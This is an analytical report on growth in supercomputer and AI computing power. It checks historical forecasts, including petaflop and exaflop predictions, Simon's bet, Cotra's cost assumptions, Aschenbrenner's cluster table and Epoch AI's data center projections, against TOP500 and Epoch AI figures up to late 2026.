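The fraction of its peak speed that a machine reaches also depends heavily on the program. The benchmark behind the TOP500 list, HPL, solves a set of equations in which every unknown appears in every equation. With 20 million unknowns, a machine does about 13 million operations for each number it stores, so it spends most of its time calculating. A second benchmark, HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients), solves equations in which almost all the coefficients are zero, as in many simulations of heat, fluids or structures. A machine does only about one multiplication and one addition for each coefficient it fetches from memory, so data movement limits its speed.

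The table gives peak speeds and HPL scores from the June edition of TOP500 (2026), and HPCG scores from TOP500's separate ranking. All figures are in petaflops, or 10^15 operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic.

| Machine | Peak | HPL | HPCG | HPCG as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,736 | 2,198 | 22.0 | 0.8% |
| El Capitan (US) | 2,821 | 1,809 | 17.4 | 0.6% |
| Aurora (US) | 1,980 | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.3% |
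| Fugaku (Japan) | 537 | 442 | 16.0 | 3.0% |

LineShine runs HPCG at 1% of its HPL speed. Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's HPL score but nearly three quarters of its HPCG score, because it has much more memory bandwidth relative to its peak speed. Fugaku set both scores in 2020, when it led both rankings. By June 2026 the leading HPL score had risen fivefold, or 1.33x a year, but the leading HPCG score had risen only 1.4-fold, or 1.06x a year. Someone who used the HPL trend to predict performance on simulations like HPCG would have expected more than three times the actual gain.

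This loss depends little on the number of chips. Kuma, a Swiss machine with Nvidia H100 chips, scores about 180 times lower than LineShine on HPL, yet it also runs HPCG at about 1% of its HPL speed. Most of the loss therefore arises inside each server, where processors wait for memory. HPCG is a poor guide to AI training, which does far more calculation for each number it fetches from memory.

### Four growth rates for AI computing

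In 2026 Epoch AI published several growth rates that all seem to describe the growth of AI computing:

| What the rate measures | Growth per year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in a quarter | 1.49x | 7x |
| Combined peak speed of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5x | 98x |
| Combined peak speed of the chips at the largest single site | 3.3x | 390x |
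| Operations used to train the largest language models | 5x | 3,100x |

The computing power sold is roughly spending multiplied by performance per dollar. Computing power sold grew about 2.5x a year and performance per dollar about 1.49x, so spending on AI chips must have grown about 1.7x a year. The quarterly figures behind Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar trend roughly agree. Spending on the chips it tracked rose from $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about 1.8x a year.

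The computing power sold grew much faster in 2023, at roughly 6x a year, according to Epoch AI. Performance per dollar was flat that year, so nearly all of the increase came from extra spending. Growth may have slowed since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations.

Sales figures cover the whole world, but the largest site reflects what one company built in one place. Epoch AI fitted its 3.3x rate to ten record-setting observations between August 2024 and May 2026. When it randomly varied the sizes and dates of the sites within their likely errors, 90% of the fitted rates fell between 2.3x and 5.1x. Because it rests on so few points over less than two years, the 3.3x rate is much less certain than the one for sales. It is also faster than the growth in the record for electric power at one site, which Epoch AI found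 doubles every ten months, or 2.3x a year. More efficient chips account for the difference.

Some of these growth rates are easy to confuse because they are equal. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that chip sales had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, the same rate it later gave for the largest site. That estimate is higher than the current 2.5x because it included the surge of 2023. Pilz and colleagues' rate for leading machines from 2019 to 2025 matches the current 2.5x for chip sales, but it covers different machines and years.

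Training compute includes time as well as hardware:

training compute = cluster speed × fraction usefully employed × training time

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A machine with Colossus's peak speed, running at 40% of that speed, would need about 73 days to do this. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year, while the performance of company machines grew 3.0x a year in their fastest number formats. Multiplying the two gives 4.2x a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of training compute growth from 2018 to 2024. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. At 1.4x a year, the largest would last 16 months by 2030. If their length stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as the machines.

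Training compute can also grow faster than the machines for a while, because a developer can use a larger share of a machine. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs needed. The cost of training grows more slowly than the compute. Dividing the 5x annual growth in training compute by the 1.49x annual growth in performance per dollar gives cost growth of 3.4x a year, close to the 3.5x that Epoch AI reports.

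One company's computing capacity can grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or 4x a year. A forecaster who applied that rate to the whole world would predict 1,000x growth in five years, about ten times what the current growth in chip sales implies.

These gaps between the rates can't last forever. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5x a year and the largest training run grows 5x, the largest run's share of the world's computing power doubles every year. Training Grok 4 used about 0.2% of the operations that all the AI chips sold through 2025 could perform in a year at 40% of their peak speed. If that share doubled every year, then after about nine years a single training run would require all the world's AI chips for a year, so at least one of the two rates must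 change by then.

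## Forecasts of the fastest scientific supercomputers

Reliable records of AI clusters cover only a few years. Since 1993, the TOP500 list has tracked the machines that scientists use to simulate weather, materials and nuclear weapons. People have been extrapolating its trends for almost as long, so it is a good place to check forecasts of whole machines made ten or more years ahead.

### How the chart became a forecast

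Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, describe how the list began. In the mid-1980s Hans Meuer, a computer scientist at the University of Mannheim, opened a yearly conference with statistics on how many supercomputers the world had. Counting them stopped making sense once manufacturers sold small models and machines of very different designs, so Meuer and Erich Strohmaier decided to rank 500 machines by speed on the Linpack test, which is now run in its HPL version. They required measured speeds because manufacturers were publishing outlandish estimates for machines that did not work reliably or did not exist.

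The fastest machine on the 1993 list ran at 59.7 billion FLOP/s, and the leader of 2026 is 37 million times as fast. That is average growth of 1.7x a year, but the growth has slowed from one thousandfold step to the next:

| Milestone | First machine on the list | Year | Growth per year since the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teraflop (10^12 FLOP/s) | ASCI Red, US | 1997 | – |
| Petaflop (10^15 FLOP/s) | Roadrunner, US | 2008 | 1.87x |
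| Exaflop (10^18 FLOP/s) | Frontier, US | 2022 | 1.64x |

The chart was so regular that extending it in a straight line became a normal way to plan. A line fitted to the data up to November 2000 put the first 100-teraflop machine in 2005 and the first petaflop machine around 2009. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 100 teraflops in 2005, and Roadrunner reached a petaflop in 2008, a year early. Planners in the US nuclear weapons programme had expected 100 teraflops a year or two before 2005, so the line was more accurate than their schedule.

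The same method puts the exaflop in 2019, eleven years after the petaflop. By 2011 most people in the field expected that date, according to Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future*.

### The petaflop came early

Researchers who based their forecasts on the technology instead of the chart were more cautious. After workshops in 1994 and 1995, the draft report *Applications and Algorithm Challenges for PetaFLOPS Computing* (1996) estimated that petaflop computing should become feasible within twenty years, or by 2016. Another common estimate in the 1990s was 2010. Roadrunner arrived eight years before the first date and two years before the second, although an early arrival does not contradict a forecast of "within twenty years".

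The forecasters' caution is understandable, since a petaflop machine built from the personal computer parts of the day would have cost some $50 billion and used 1,000 MW. They probably underrated how many more processors buyers would pay for. Strohmaier and colleagues found that speeds on the TOP500 list grew 1.91x a year until 2008, whereas Moore's law, taken as a doubling every 18 months, would have given 1.59x. The number of processors in a typical new machine grew 1.29x a year over the same period, which is more than enough to explain the difference.

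### Kogge's exascale study

In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked what it would take to gain the next factor of a thousand in about half the time. It wanted an exaflop by 2015 from a machine that used at most 20 MW and filled at most 500 racks. The computer engineer Peter Kogge led the expert panel that studied the question, as he describes in *The Tops in Flops* (2011). The power limit was meant to control running costs. HPCwire's *Powering Up Exascale* (2011) put electricity at about $1 million per megawatt a year, and the largest machines of the time already cost $5 million to $10 million a year to power.

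At 10^18 operations a second, 20 MW allows 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Arithmetic circuits needed about 70 at the time, and the panel expected them to need only 5 to 10 within a decade. Moving the data was much harder. Each operation takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, so almost 200 bits have to travel to or from memory, often more than once. Kogge expected a conventional design in 2015 to use 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation, or 1 to 10 GW for an exaflop machine.

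The panel therefore designed a machine from scratch. William Dally, then at Stanford, sketched a chip with 742 simple cores and memory chips attached directly to it. The chip would run at 0.5 volts, about half the usual voltage, to save power. A rack of 384 such chips would reach almost 2 petaflops, and 583 racks an exaflop. The machine would use 67 MW, more than three times the limit, and a later study gave 500 MW as a more realistic figure. It would also have over 160 million cores. Programs already used only 5% to 10% of a supercomputer's peak speed, and Kogge expected that share to fall sharply as the number of cores grew.

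The panel reported in September 2008 that the technology trends of the time were "insufficient" for exascale machines within five to ten years, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*. Frontier took almost fourteen years, so the panel was right. Kogge's 2011 article was more pessimistic and suggested that a practical exaflop machine might not be possible "anytime in the foreseeable future", but Frontier reached the list eleven years later.

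The 67 MW estimate also fits later hardware well. Frontier has a peak of 2.06 exaflops and uses 24.6 MW, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). That is 12 MW per exaflop of peak speed, or 18 MW per exaflop on HPL, so Frontier met DARPA's power limit seven years after DARPA's date. If efficiency had doubled every 2.6 years, as in Koomey's law, the panel's 67 MW for 2015 would have fallen to about 10 MW by 2022.

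Kogge's worry about data movement was justified too. On HPCG, a benchmark limited by memory speed, Frontier reaches only 14 petaflops. If it draws as much power on HPCG as on HPL, each useful operation uses about 1,750 picojoules, which is within the range Kogge gave for conventional designs.

### Simon's bet

A year after the panel's report, government planners still hoped to reach an exaflop early. The workshop behind the US Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing* met in December 2009 to discuss how to build exascale machines by 2018.

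Horst Simon, deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and one of the list's four editors, thought this was too optimistic. In 2010 he bet Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, $1,000 that there would be no exascale machine by 2019. Lippert doubled the stakes in June 2011. Simon explained his reasons and the exact terms in a 2013 TOP500 interview, *"No Exascale for You!" An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon*. Simon would lose if a machine with an HPL score above one exaflop led the list by November 2019, the same year the straight line gave.

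Simon said that extrapolating the trend had worked for the teraflop and the petaflop but would now fail, because clock speeds had stopped rising in 2004 and power had become the main constraint. He attributed recent large gains in efficiency to a one-time switch to accelerators and simpler cores. "There is no more magic – we're maxed out," he said. The best machines needed 1 to 2 MW per petaflop, so at that rate an exaflop would take 1 to 2 GW.

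Simon won easily. A year after the deadline, the fastest machine on the list was Japan's Fugaku, at 442 petaflops, less than half an exaflop. But he was wrong that efficiency gains were used up. Frontier uses 0.018 MW per petaflop, 55 to 110 times less than his figure for 2013. He had better grounds for the other reason he gave in 2011, when he said that "everyone is talking about exascale but nobody is doing anything about it" and that the US government was not budgeting enough to develop the technology.

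Simon also offered to bet that all ten of the fastest machines would use accelerators by 2015. In 2026, two of the top ten still do not, including the fastest.

| Forecast or target | Speed | Date given | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petaflop workshops, 1996 | Petaflop | By 2016 | 2008 | Up to 8 years too late |
| Common estimate, 1990s | Petaflop | 2010 | 2008 | 2 years too late |
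| Line through the list up to 2000 | Petaflop | 2009 | 2008 | 1 year too late |
| DARPA's target, 2007 | Exaflop | 2015 | 2022 | 7 years too early |
| Energy Department's goal, 2009 | Exaflop | 2018 | 2022 | 4 years too early |
| Line through 1997 and 2008 | Exaflop | 2019 | 2022 | 3 years too early |
| Simon's bet, 2010 | Exaflop | Not by 2019 | 2022 | Correct |

Extrapolating the exponential trend predicted the arrival of petaflop computing more accurately than experts did, but experts who expected the trend to break were more accurate about exaflop computing. The extrapolated exaflop date was fairly close, though the error looks larger when measured in performance. The trend implied 2.4 exaflops by late 2020, more than five times Fugaku's score.

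The 2022 date covers only machines on the TOP500 list. China is known to have several exascale machines that it has not submitted, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), and one of them may have reached an exaflop before Frontier.

### Why the list slowed down

In the 2015 paper, Simon and his co-editors looked for the cause of the slowdown by comparing growth in the number of processors per machine with growth in speed per processor. They counted a chip with many cores as one processor.

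| Growth per year | Until 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors per new machine | 1.29x | 1.07x |
| HPL speed per processor | 1.45x | 1.45x |
| Product of the two | 1.87x | 1.55x |
| Measured speed on the list | 1.91x | 1.55x (last place) |

Speed per processor grew steadily throughout, because chipmakers added cores after clock speeds stalled. The slowdown occurred entirely because machines had almost stopped getting bigger. The sample leaves out machines with accelerators, which made up a fifth of the list by late 2015, so it represents ordinary machines better than it represents the fastest ones.

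The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* instead blames the end of Dennard scaling. The two explanations are compatible. Once the power used by each processor stopped falling as fast as before, each processor a laboratory added raised its electricity bill, which was limited.

The record-holders of the past fifteen years fit this account. Japan's K computer led the list in November 2011 with 10.5 petaflops and used 12 to 13 MW. LineShine, the current leader, has 2,198 petaflops and uses 42 MW. Speed therefore grew 1.44x a year, with efficiency contributing 1.33x and power only 1.09x. The power of the leading AI machines, by contrast, has doubled every year since 2019. Scientific machines have kept up with the improvement in chips, but nobody has been willing to increase their power and budgets as quickly.

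Laboratories have also been replacing machines more slowly. Until 2012 about 190 of the 500 machines were new on each list, enough to replace the whole list in 16 months. By June 2015 the machines in the top ten were older than ever, and The Next Platform (2015) reported that turnover was the slowest since 1993. It also suggested that some buyers were delaying purchases until exascale technology arrived.

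Slower replacement can't explain a lasting slowdown by itself. If the average machine stays on the list three years longer, the list falls three years behind the newest technology but then grows as fast as before. Slower replacement is also partly a result of slower growth, since a machine drops off the list only when enough faster ones appear. The stall in machine size is therefore the more basic cause.

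Strohmaier and colleagues expected the slowdown to last. Over the following decade, they wrote, speeds would probably grow about 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Burt (2015), in *Supercomputing Trends*, gives the figures for November 2015, which allow a check after exactly eleven years:

| | November 2015 | November 2026 | Total growth | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | 33.9 petaflops | 2,198 petaflops | 65x | 1.46x |
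| All 500 together | 420 petaflops | 19,570 petaflops | 47x | 1.42x |
| 500th machine | 0.204 petaflops | 2.857 petaflops | 14x | 1.27x |

Their forecast was much closer than an extrapolation of the old trend, but it was still too high, by a factor of about two for the whole list and seven for last place. They had warned that growth would slow further when Moore's law weakened.

### The 2026 lists

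LineShine entered the list at number one in June 2026. Its score is about twice the 1.1 exaflops that put Frontier first four years earlier, so the record has grown only 1.19x a year since 2022. LineShine is faster because it uses far more power. It performs 52 billion operations per second per watt, slightly fewer than Frontier's 55 billion.

If speeds had kept growing as they did between 1997 and 2008, the fastest machine in June 2026 would have reached about 80 exaflops, 37 times LineShine's score. At the growth rate since 2022, the record will take another 21 years to reach that speed. The shortfall looks much smaller against a more recent trend. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) puts the list's trend line at a peak of about 8 exaflops for late 2025, when the leader, El Capitan, had 2.8. Reaching 8 exaflops by then would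 have taken growth of about 1.7x a year since 2008.

The November 2026 list had 27 new machines, a record low "by a wide margin" according to TOP500 (2026), and the top ten did not change. At that rate, replacing the whole list would take more than nine years. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose 4.4% in six months, a rate of 9% a year. But it rose 31% over the full year, from 14.99 to 19.57 exaflops, and LineShine accounts for almost half of that increase. With so few new machines, growth over six months depends mostly on whether one very large machine joined the list.

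### Whether AI buyers took the hardware

The number of new machines fell from 45 in November 2025 to 27 a year later, while memory prices rose more than fivefold. That timing fits the organisers' explanation that AI companies have bought up the hardware. Laboratories are also finding new ways to pay for machines. Oak Ridge's Lux, which entered the November list at number 14, is a partnership with the chipmaker AMD, which gets about half of the machine's computing time, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026).

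Most of the fall from about 190 new machines per list to 45 happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off the rush for AI chips, so AI can't explain the decline. TOP500 (2020) had already reported the fewest new entries since 1993 and a flattening growth curve in November 2020.

Some of the fall may also come from owners not submitting their machines. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) reports that interest among submitters has been waning for years. The national laboratories in China and a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois run large machines without submitting them. Submissions can also jump, as when the number of Chinese machines on the list rose from 37 to 109 in the second half of 2015. The number of new entries therefore depends on how many owners submit results as well as how many machines they buy.

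The next few years may help show which of these explanations is right. If the shortage is the main cause, the number of new machines should recover once laboratories can buy memory at normal prices, but it will stay low if owners have lost interest. The top-ranked machine will be a poor test because it depends on a few government purchases planned years ahead. Oak Ridge, for example, expects its next leading machine, Discovery, in 2028.

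### What the list leaves out

AI companies' own machines also rarely appear on the list, although Microsoft's Eagle ranked seventh in June 2026. In a statement quoted by ITPro, the organisers say growth has shifted to "AI factories", and from capability systems, which put a whole machine to work on one hard problem, to capacity systems, which run many smaller jobs. The list's slowdown is therefore weak evidence of how fast the world's computing power is growing.

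Because HPL uses 64-bit arithmetic, a machine's rank on the list is also a poor guide to how well it would train AI models. In a companion test, HPL-MxP, machines can do most of the calculation in lower-precision formats and still reach a 64-bit answer. El Capitan leads that test with 16.7 exaflops, and LineShine is fourth with 7.9. SoftBank's CHIE-4, which has Nvidia's Blackwell chips, ranks 21st on HPL but seventh on HPL-MxP, where it runs 24 times as fast as it does on HPL.

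Strohmaier and colleagues argued in 2015 that a different benchmark would change individual rankings but not the long-run trend. They compared the number-one machines with the winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for outstanding performance on a real scientific program. From 1993 to 2014 the number-one machines sped up 1.89x a year and the prize-winning programs 1.85x, and the programs ran on average at half the top machine's HPL speed. The two series have a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale, but that is weak evidence, because any two quantities that both grow a hundred-thousandfold will correlate strongly. The similar growth rates are more convincing, but they come from a period when HPL and real programs sped up together. Since 2020 the HPL record has grown far faster than the HPCG record.

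The list's dates are also less reliable than they were. China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, after the United States restricted Chinese supercomputer makers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign*. The organisers described LineShine as "previously unlisted" when it appeared in June 2026, so that date shows when its owners chose to publish a score, and the machine may have reached that speed earlier.

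## Forecasts of AI clusters, their cost and their power

AI companies rarely submit their machines to the TOP500 list, so anyone checking a forecast of AI computing must rely on outside estimates. Six forecasts from 2018 to 2025 are specific enough to check at the end of 2026. Three concern the amount or cost of computation used for the largest models, and three concern the size, cost and power of the machines.

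### Training compute after the 3.4-month trend

Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI reported in 2018 that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They gave no numerical forecast, but wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would not continue in the short term. The trend stopped almost immediately. If compute had kept growing at that rate, 11.5x a year, from AlphaGo Zero, the largest system in their data, the largest model of May 2020 would have used about 10^26 operations. GPT-3 used nearly 400 times less.

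In January 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that the 3.4-month trend could not last because of cost, the supply of chips and engineering difficulty. They calculated that if it continued, the largest training run would cost more than annual US GDP by the end of 2026.

They were right about that trend. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from GPT-3 onwards, the largest training run of December 2026 would take about 2.7 × 10^30 operations. All the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 20.2 million H100e, would need more than ten years to do that at 40% of their peak speed. Compute has actually grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Over six and a half years, the faster rate would give about 230 times as much compute.

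Lohn and Musser's reasons were a poor guide to what came next. Cost did rule out the old growth rate, which would have required spending on the largest run to grow about eightfold a year. But companies raised spending 3.5x a year, a rate that Lohn and Musser's argument gave no basis for predicting or excluding. Chip supply was a weaker limit than it looked, since the computing power sold rose roughly sixfold in 2023. Engineering did not stop the growth either. By February 2025 xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips at once, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Training compute has grown more than 2,000-fold since Lohn and Musser published their paper.

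### Cotra's assumptions about prices and budgets

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on when AI might transform the economy. This required forecasting hardware prices and budgets. Cotra's central assumptions were that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years, and that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, with that cost doubling every two years afterward.

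The hardware assumption was accurate. It matches the trend in AI chip launch prices, and over six years it falls only a factor of two behind the faster rate in Epoch AI's sales data.

Cotra's spending assumption of $1 billion was about right for 2025 but very wrong about growth. Training Grok 4, one of the largest runs of that year, would take a machine the size of Colossus about 73 days. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus at $10.5 billion in February 2025. If the machine lasts four years, 73 days are about 5% of its life, or $525 million, before electricity and salaries. The $1 billion was therefore too high by at most a factor of two.

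The cost of training has been growing 3.5x a year, however, while Cotra assumed 1.41x. At those rates, actual spending would have overtaken the forecast in the spring of 2026. Cotra's forecast reaches $5.7 billion by mid-2030, while growth of 3.5x a year from Grok 4's cost would reach about $280 billion, fifty times as much and hard to believe for a single training run. The true figure will probably lie between the two, so neither rate is safe to extend to 2030.

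### How big the largest site is

Forecasts since 2024 have concerned machines more than models. Epoch AI tracks the record for the largest single site by computing power, which has doubled every seven months since August 2024:

| Date | Site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
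| October 2025 | Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.11 million |

On 27 November 2026, Epoch AI's list of sites still showed Colossus 2 as it stood on 15 June, with 1.11 million H100e and 946 MW of IT power. On 30 November, Epoch AI reported 1.48 million H100e and 1,246 MW. The dashboard's 1.5 million is the 1.48 million figure, rounded.

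The increase probably came from half of the site's last building starting up early, though Epoch AI does not give a reason in its list. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), last updated in August, projected that this building would raise the site to 1.82 million H100e and 1,531 MW in February 2027. The 300 MW and the computing power that Epoch AI added in late November are each almost exactly half of the increase projected for the building.

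The seven-month trend reaches about 1.5 million H100e at the end of November. Colossus 2 is on that trend by the higher estimate and about three months behind it by the lower one. Both results are within the margin of error, since Epoch AI expects its figures for record sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true computing power, and within three months of the true date, 80% of the time.

Colossus 2 may not be one cluster, which matters for scoring forecasts about clusters. Epoch AI quotes SpaceX's stock market filing, which describes the first 110,000 processors and the next 110,000 as separate clusters, followed by an expansion of at least 220,000 more. If the expansion is a separate cluster, it is the largest at the site, with about 556,000 H100e. If SpaceXAI has joined everything together, the whole site is one cluster.

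### Aschenbrenner's table

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published Situational Awareness, a widely read series of essays. It included a table of the largest training clusters up to 2030, in round numbers. The last column gives Epoch AI's estimates and projections for the largest site.

| Year | Computing power | Power | Cost | Largest site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million H100e | 1 GW | Tens of billions of dollars | 1.5 million H100e, 1.2 GW, about $47 billion |
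| 2028 | 10 million H100e | 10 GW | Hundreds of billions | 4.1 million H100e, 1.6 GW, $62 billion (early 2028) |
| 2030 | 100 million H100e | 100 GW | Over $1 trillion | – |

The 2026 row is right in all three columns, which is impressive for a forecast of tenfold growth made two and a half years ahead. If the largest cluster is only 556,000 H100e, the forecast for computing power was about double the actual figure, which is still close.

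The forecasts in the 2028 row look much too high. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, to be the largest site by computing power in early 2028, with less than half the forecast amount. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should have the most power in mid-2028, with 2,263 MW of IT power, less than a quarter of the forecast 10 GW.

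The two errors differ because the table has computing power and electricity use both growing tenfold every two years. Every row uses one kW per H100e, which leaves out any improvement in efficiency. Colossus 2 already needs only 0.84 kW per H100e, and Hyperion should need 0.39 kW. At Hyperion's efficiency, 10 million H100e would take 4 GW.

Aschenbrenner's forecast that computing power would grow tenfold every two years, or 3.2x a year, has so far almost matched the 3.3x a year in Epoch AI's record series. The forecast will fail in 2028 only if no site larger than those now under construction is running by then.

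### Six months ahead of a 2025 forecast

Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus as it stood in March 2025 and projected 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW for June 2030. Their growth rates imply 0.9 million H100 equivalents, $20 billion and 950 MW for November 2026.

Comparing those numbers directly with Epoch AI's would be misleading. Their power figure includes cooling and Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 does not. Their cost covers only hardware, whereas Epoch AI's includes land, buildings and electrical equipment. A fairer test applies their growth rates to Epoch AI's own estimates for Colossus in early 2025:

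| Quantity | Early 2025 | Growth per year | Implied for November 2026 | Colossus 2 | Actual / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 200,000 H100e | 2.5x | 0.92 million | 1.48 million | 1.6 |
| IT power | 278 MW | 2.0x | 880 MW | 1,246 MW | 1.4 |
| Total capital cost | $10.5 billion | 1.9x | $31 billion | About $47 billion | 1.5 |

The largest site is six to eight months ahead of the forecast on all three measures, which is a good result for a forecast made 20 months ahead. With the estimates that Epoch AI was still giving on 27 November, the forecast would have been nearly perfect, with all three ratios at 1.2 or less. If the right comparison is a cluster of 556,000 H100e, the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.7. The definition of a cluster therefore makes a larger difference than any error in the growth rates.

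The cost row is not an independent check, because Epoch AI's cost for almost every site, including the $47 billion for Colossus 2, works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If companies paid more for memory in 2026, these costs would not reflect it.

Pilz and colleagues also published a rounded forecast for June 2026 of 500,000 H100e and 300,000 chips. By the middle of that month, Colossus 2 had 1.11 million H100e and about 440,000 chips. Two months earlier it had only half as many, and the largest site was New Carlisle with 690,000 H100e. The size of the largest cluster rises in steps, so how accurate a forecast looks in any single month depends partly on luck.

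Their next forecasts look likely to hold. They projected 3 million H100e and 2 GW for June 2028, and Hyperion should exceed that computing power at the start of that year. The 2030 forecast is much harder to judge because builders have not started on most of the sites needed to meet it.

### Five sites that were due to reach a gigawatt

Besides fitting trends, Epoch AI studies satellite images, building permits and company statements to work out when each data center will start up. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted that five sites would pass 1 GW of total facility power in 2026 and named the month for each.

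The table compares those dates with Epoch AI's later estimates. Total power is IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's default ratio, which is 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for the other two.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Estimated date | IT power | Total power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January | 23 March | 910 MW | 1,090 MW | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February | 15 June | 946 MW | 1,320 MW | 4 months |
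| Microsoft, Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March, borderline | Not by 30 November | 636 MW | 760 MW | Over 8 months |
| Meta Prometheus | May | Not by 30 November | 676 MW | 810 MW | Over 6 months |
| OpenAI, Stargate Abilene | July | 1 November | 824 MW | 1,150 MW | 4 months |

None of the five sites reached a gigawatt on time. Two have still not reached it, and the other three were two to four months late. Delays of that length are close to the margin of error Epoch AI gives for its dates, but random errors would have made some sites early, so the forecasts were too optimistic as a group.

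The reasons differ from site to site. In Abilene, Texas, the buildings looked finished before they were working. Oracle, which owns the chips, posted in April 2026 that 200 MW was operational, and Epoch AI then moved its estimated date for the last two buildings from July to November (*Changelog*, 2026). Oracle has confirmed that it delivered six of the eight buildings by 10 September. It has not given a date for the other two, so Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates one.

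Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is harder to define because it combines tents, rented space and ordinary data center buildings, and part of it dates from 2017. In January Epoch AI expected it to pass 1,360 MW by late 2026, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). In April someone in the industry told the researchers that five of the buildings and one tent were not for AI, so the researchers excluded them. By October Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) put the site's IT power at 471 MW and projected 1,022 MW for the third quarter of 2028. The estimate rose to 676 MW at the end of November.

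Such revisions also affect the record series. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Prometheus as the largest site in both February, with 490,000 H100e, and May, with 760,000. In October it credited the site with only 536,000, so two of the ten observations behind the seven-month doubling may not have been records. Analysts also disagree about which site reached a gigawatt first. Epoch AI lists New Carlisle, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth, according to *Data Centers 2026*.

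Shorter-term forecasts were not reliably better. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected how several sites would grow over the next few months. Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100e two weeks ahead of the projected date, and Abilene reached 1 million on the projected date, by Epoch AI's own estimate. But New Carlisle's next expansion came four months late, and Prometheus had about half of the computing power projected for October.

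Epoch AI's forecast of computing power for 2026 as a whole was more useful than the forecast dates. In November 2025 it expected Colossus 2 to be the year's largest site, with 1.4 million H100e. It identified the right site, and its estimate a year later was 1.48 million H100e.

### Hyperion, from 5 million to 3.7 million

In the same announcement, Epoch AI estimated that Hyperion would have the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips (H100e) once complete. By June 2026, the projection was 3.7 million for January 2028, and the dashboard still showed that number in November. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026), updated in September, has a newer projection of 4.1 million H100e and 1,632 MW of IT power.

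The forecast fell by less than the difference between these numbers, because the figure of five million was for the finished campus and the lower figures are for the first phase. At the time of the five million figure, Epoch AI said the campus's completion date was unclear. The date for the first phase, January 2028, has not changed since November 2025. Workers had roofed two buildings by April 2026.

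Meta says the campus will have a capacity of 5 GW when complete, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence of that much capacity at this location. The power company's plans show a load of about 1.8 GW. The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* reports a projected cost of over $200 billion and ten gas-fired power plants with a combined capacity of more than 7 GW. At Epoch AI's usual $38 billion per gigawatt, 5 GW would cost $190 billion, so the $200 billion probably covers the whole campus and Epoch AI's $62 billion only the first phase.

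Other projections have fallen by more. Fairwater in Wisconsin was also due to reach 5 million H100e, in September 2027. Its first phase started up in April 2026, a month late, but Epoch AI now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was forecast to have 3.7 million H100e by November 2027. In *AI data centers updates* (2026), Epoch AI cut that forecast by 39% on 30 October 2026, to 2.25 million, after concluding that the site would use fewer of Nvidia's new Rubin chips and more of the older generation. A change in chips can lower the forecast of a site's computing power even if the building and its power supply stay on schedule.

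### Power

When Pilz and colleagues named electricity as the likely main obstacle, nobody had reported a campus above 1 GW. They thought that 2 GW in 2028 was likely feasible, but that 9 GW in 2030 would face severe problems with permits and equipment.

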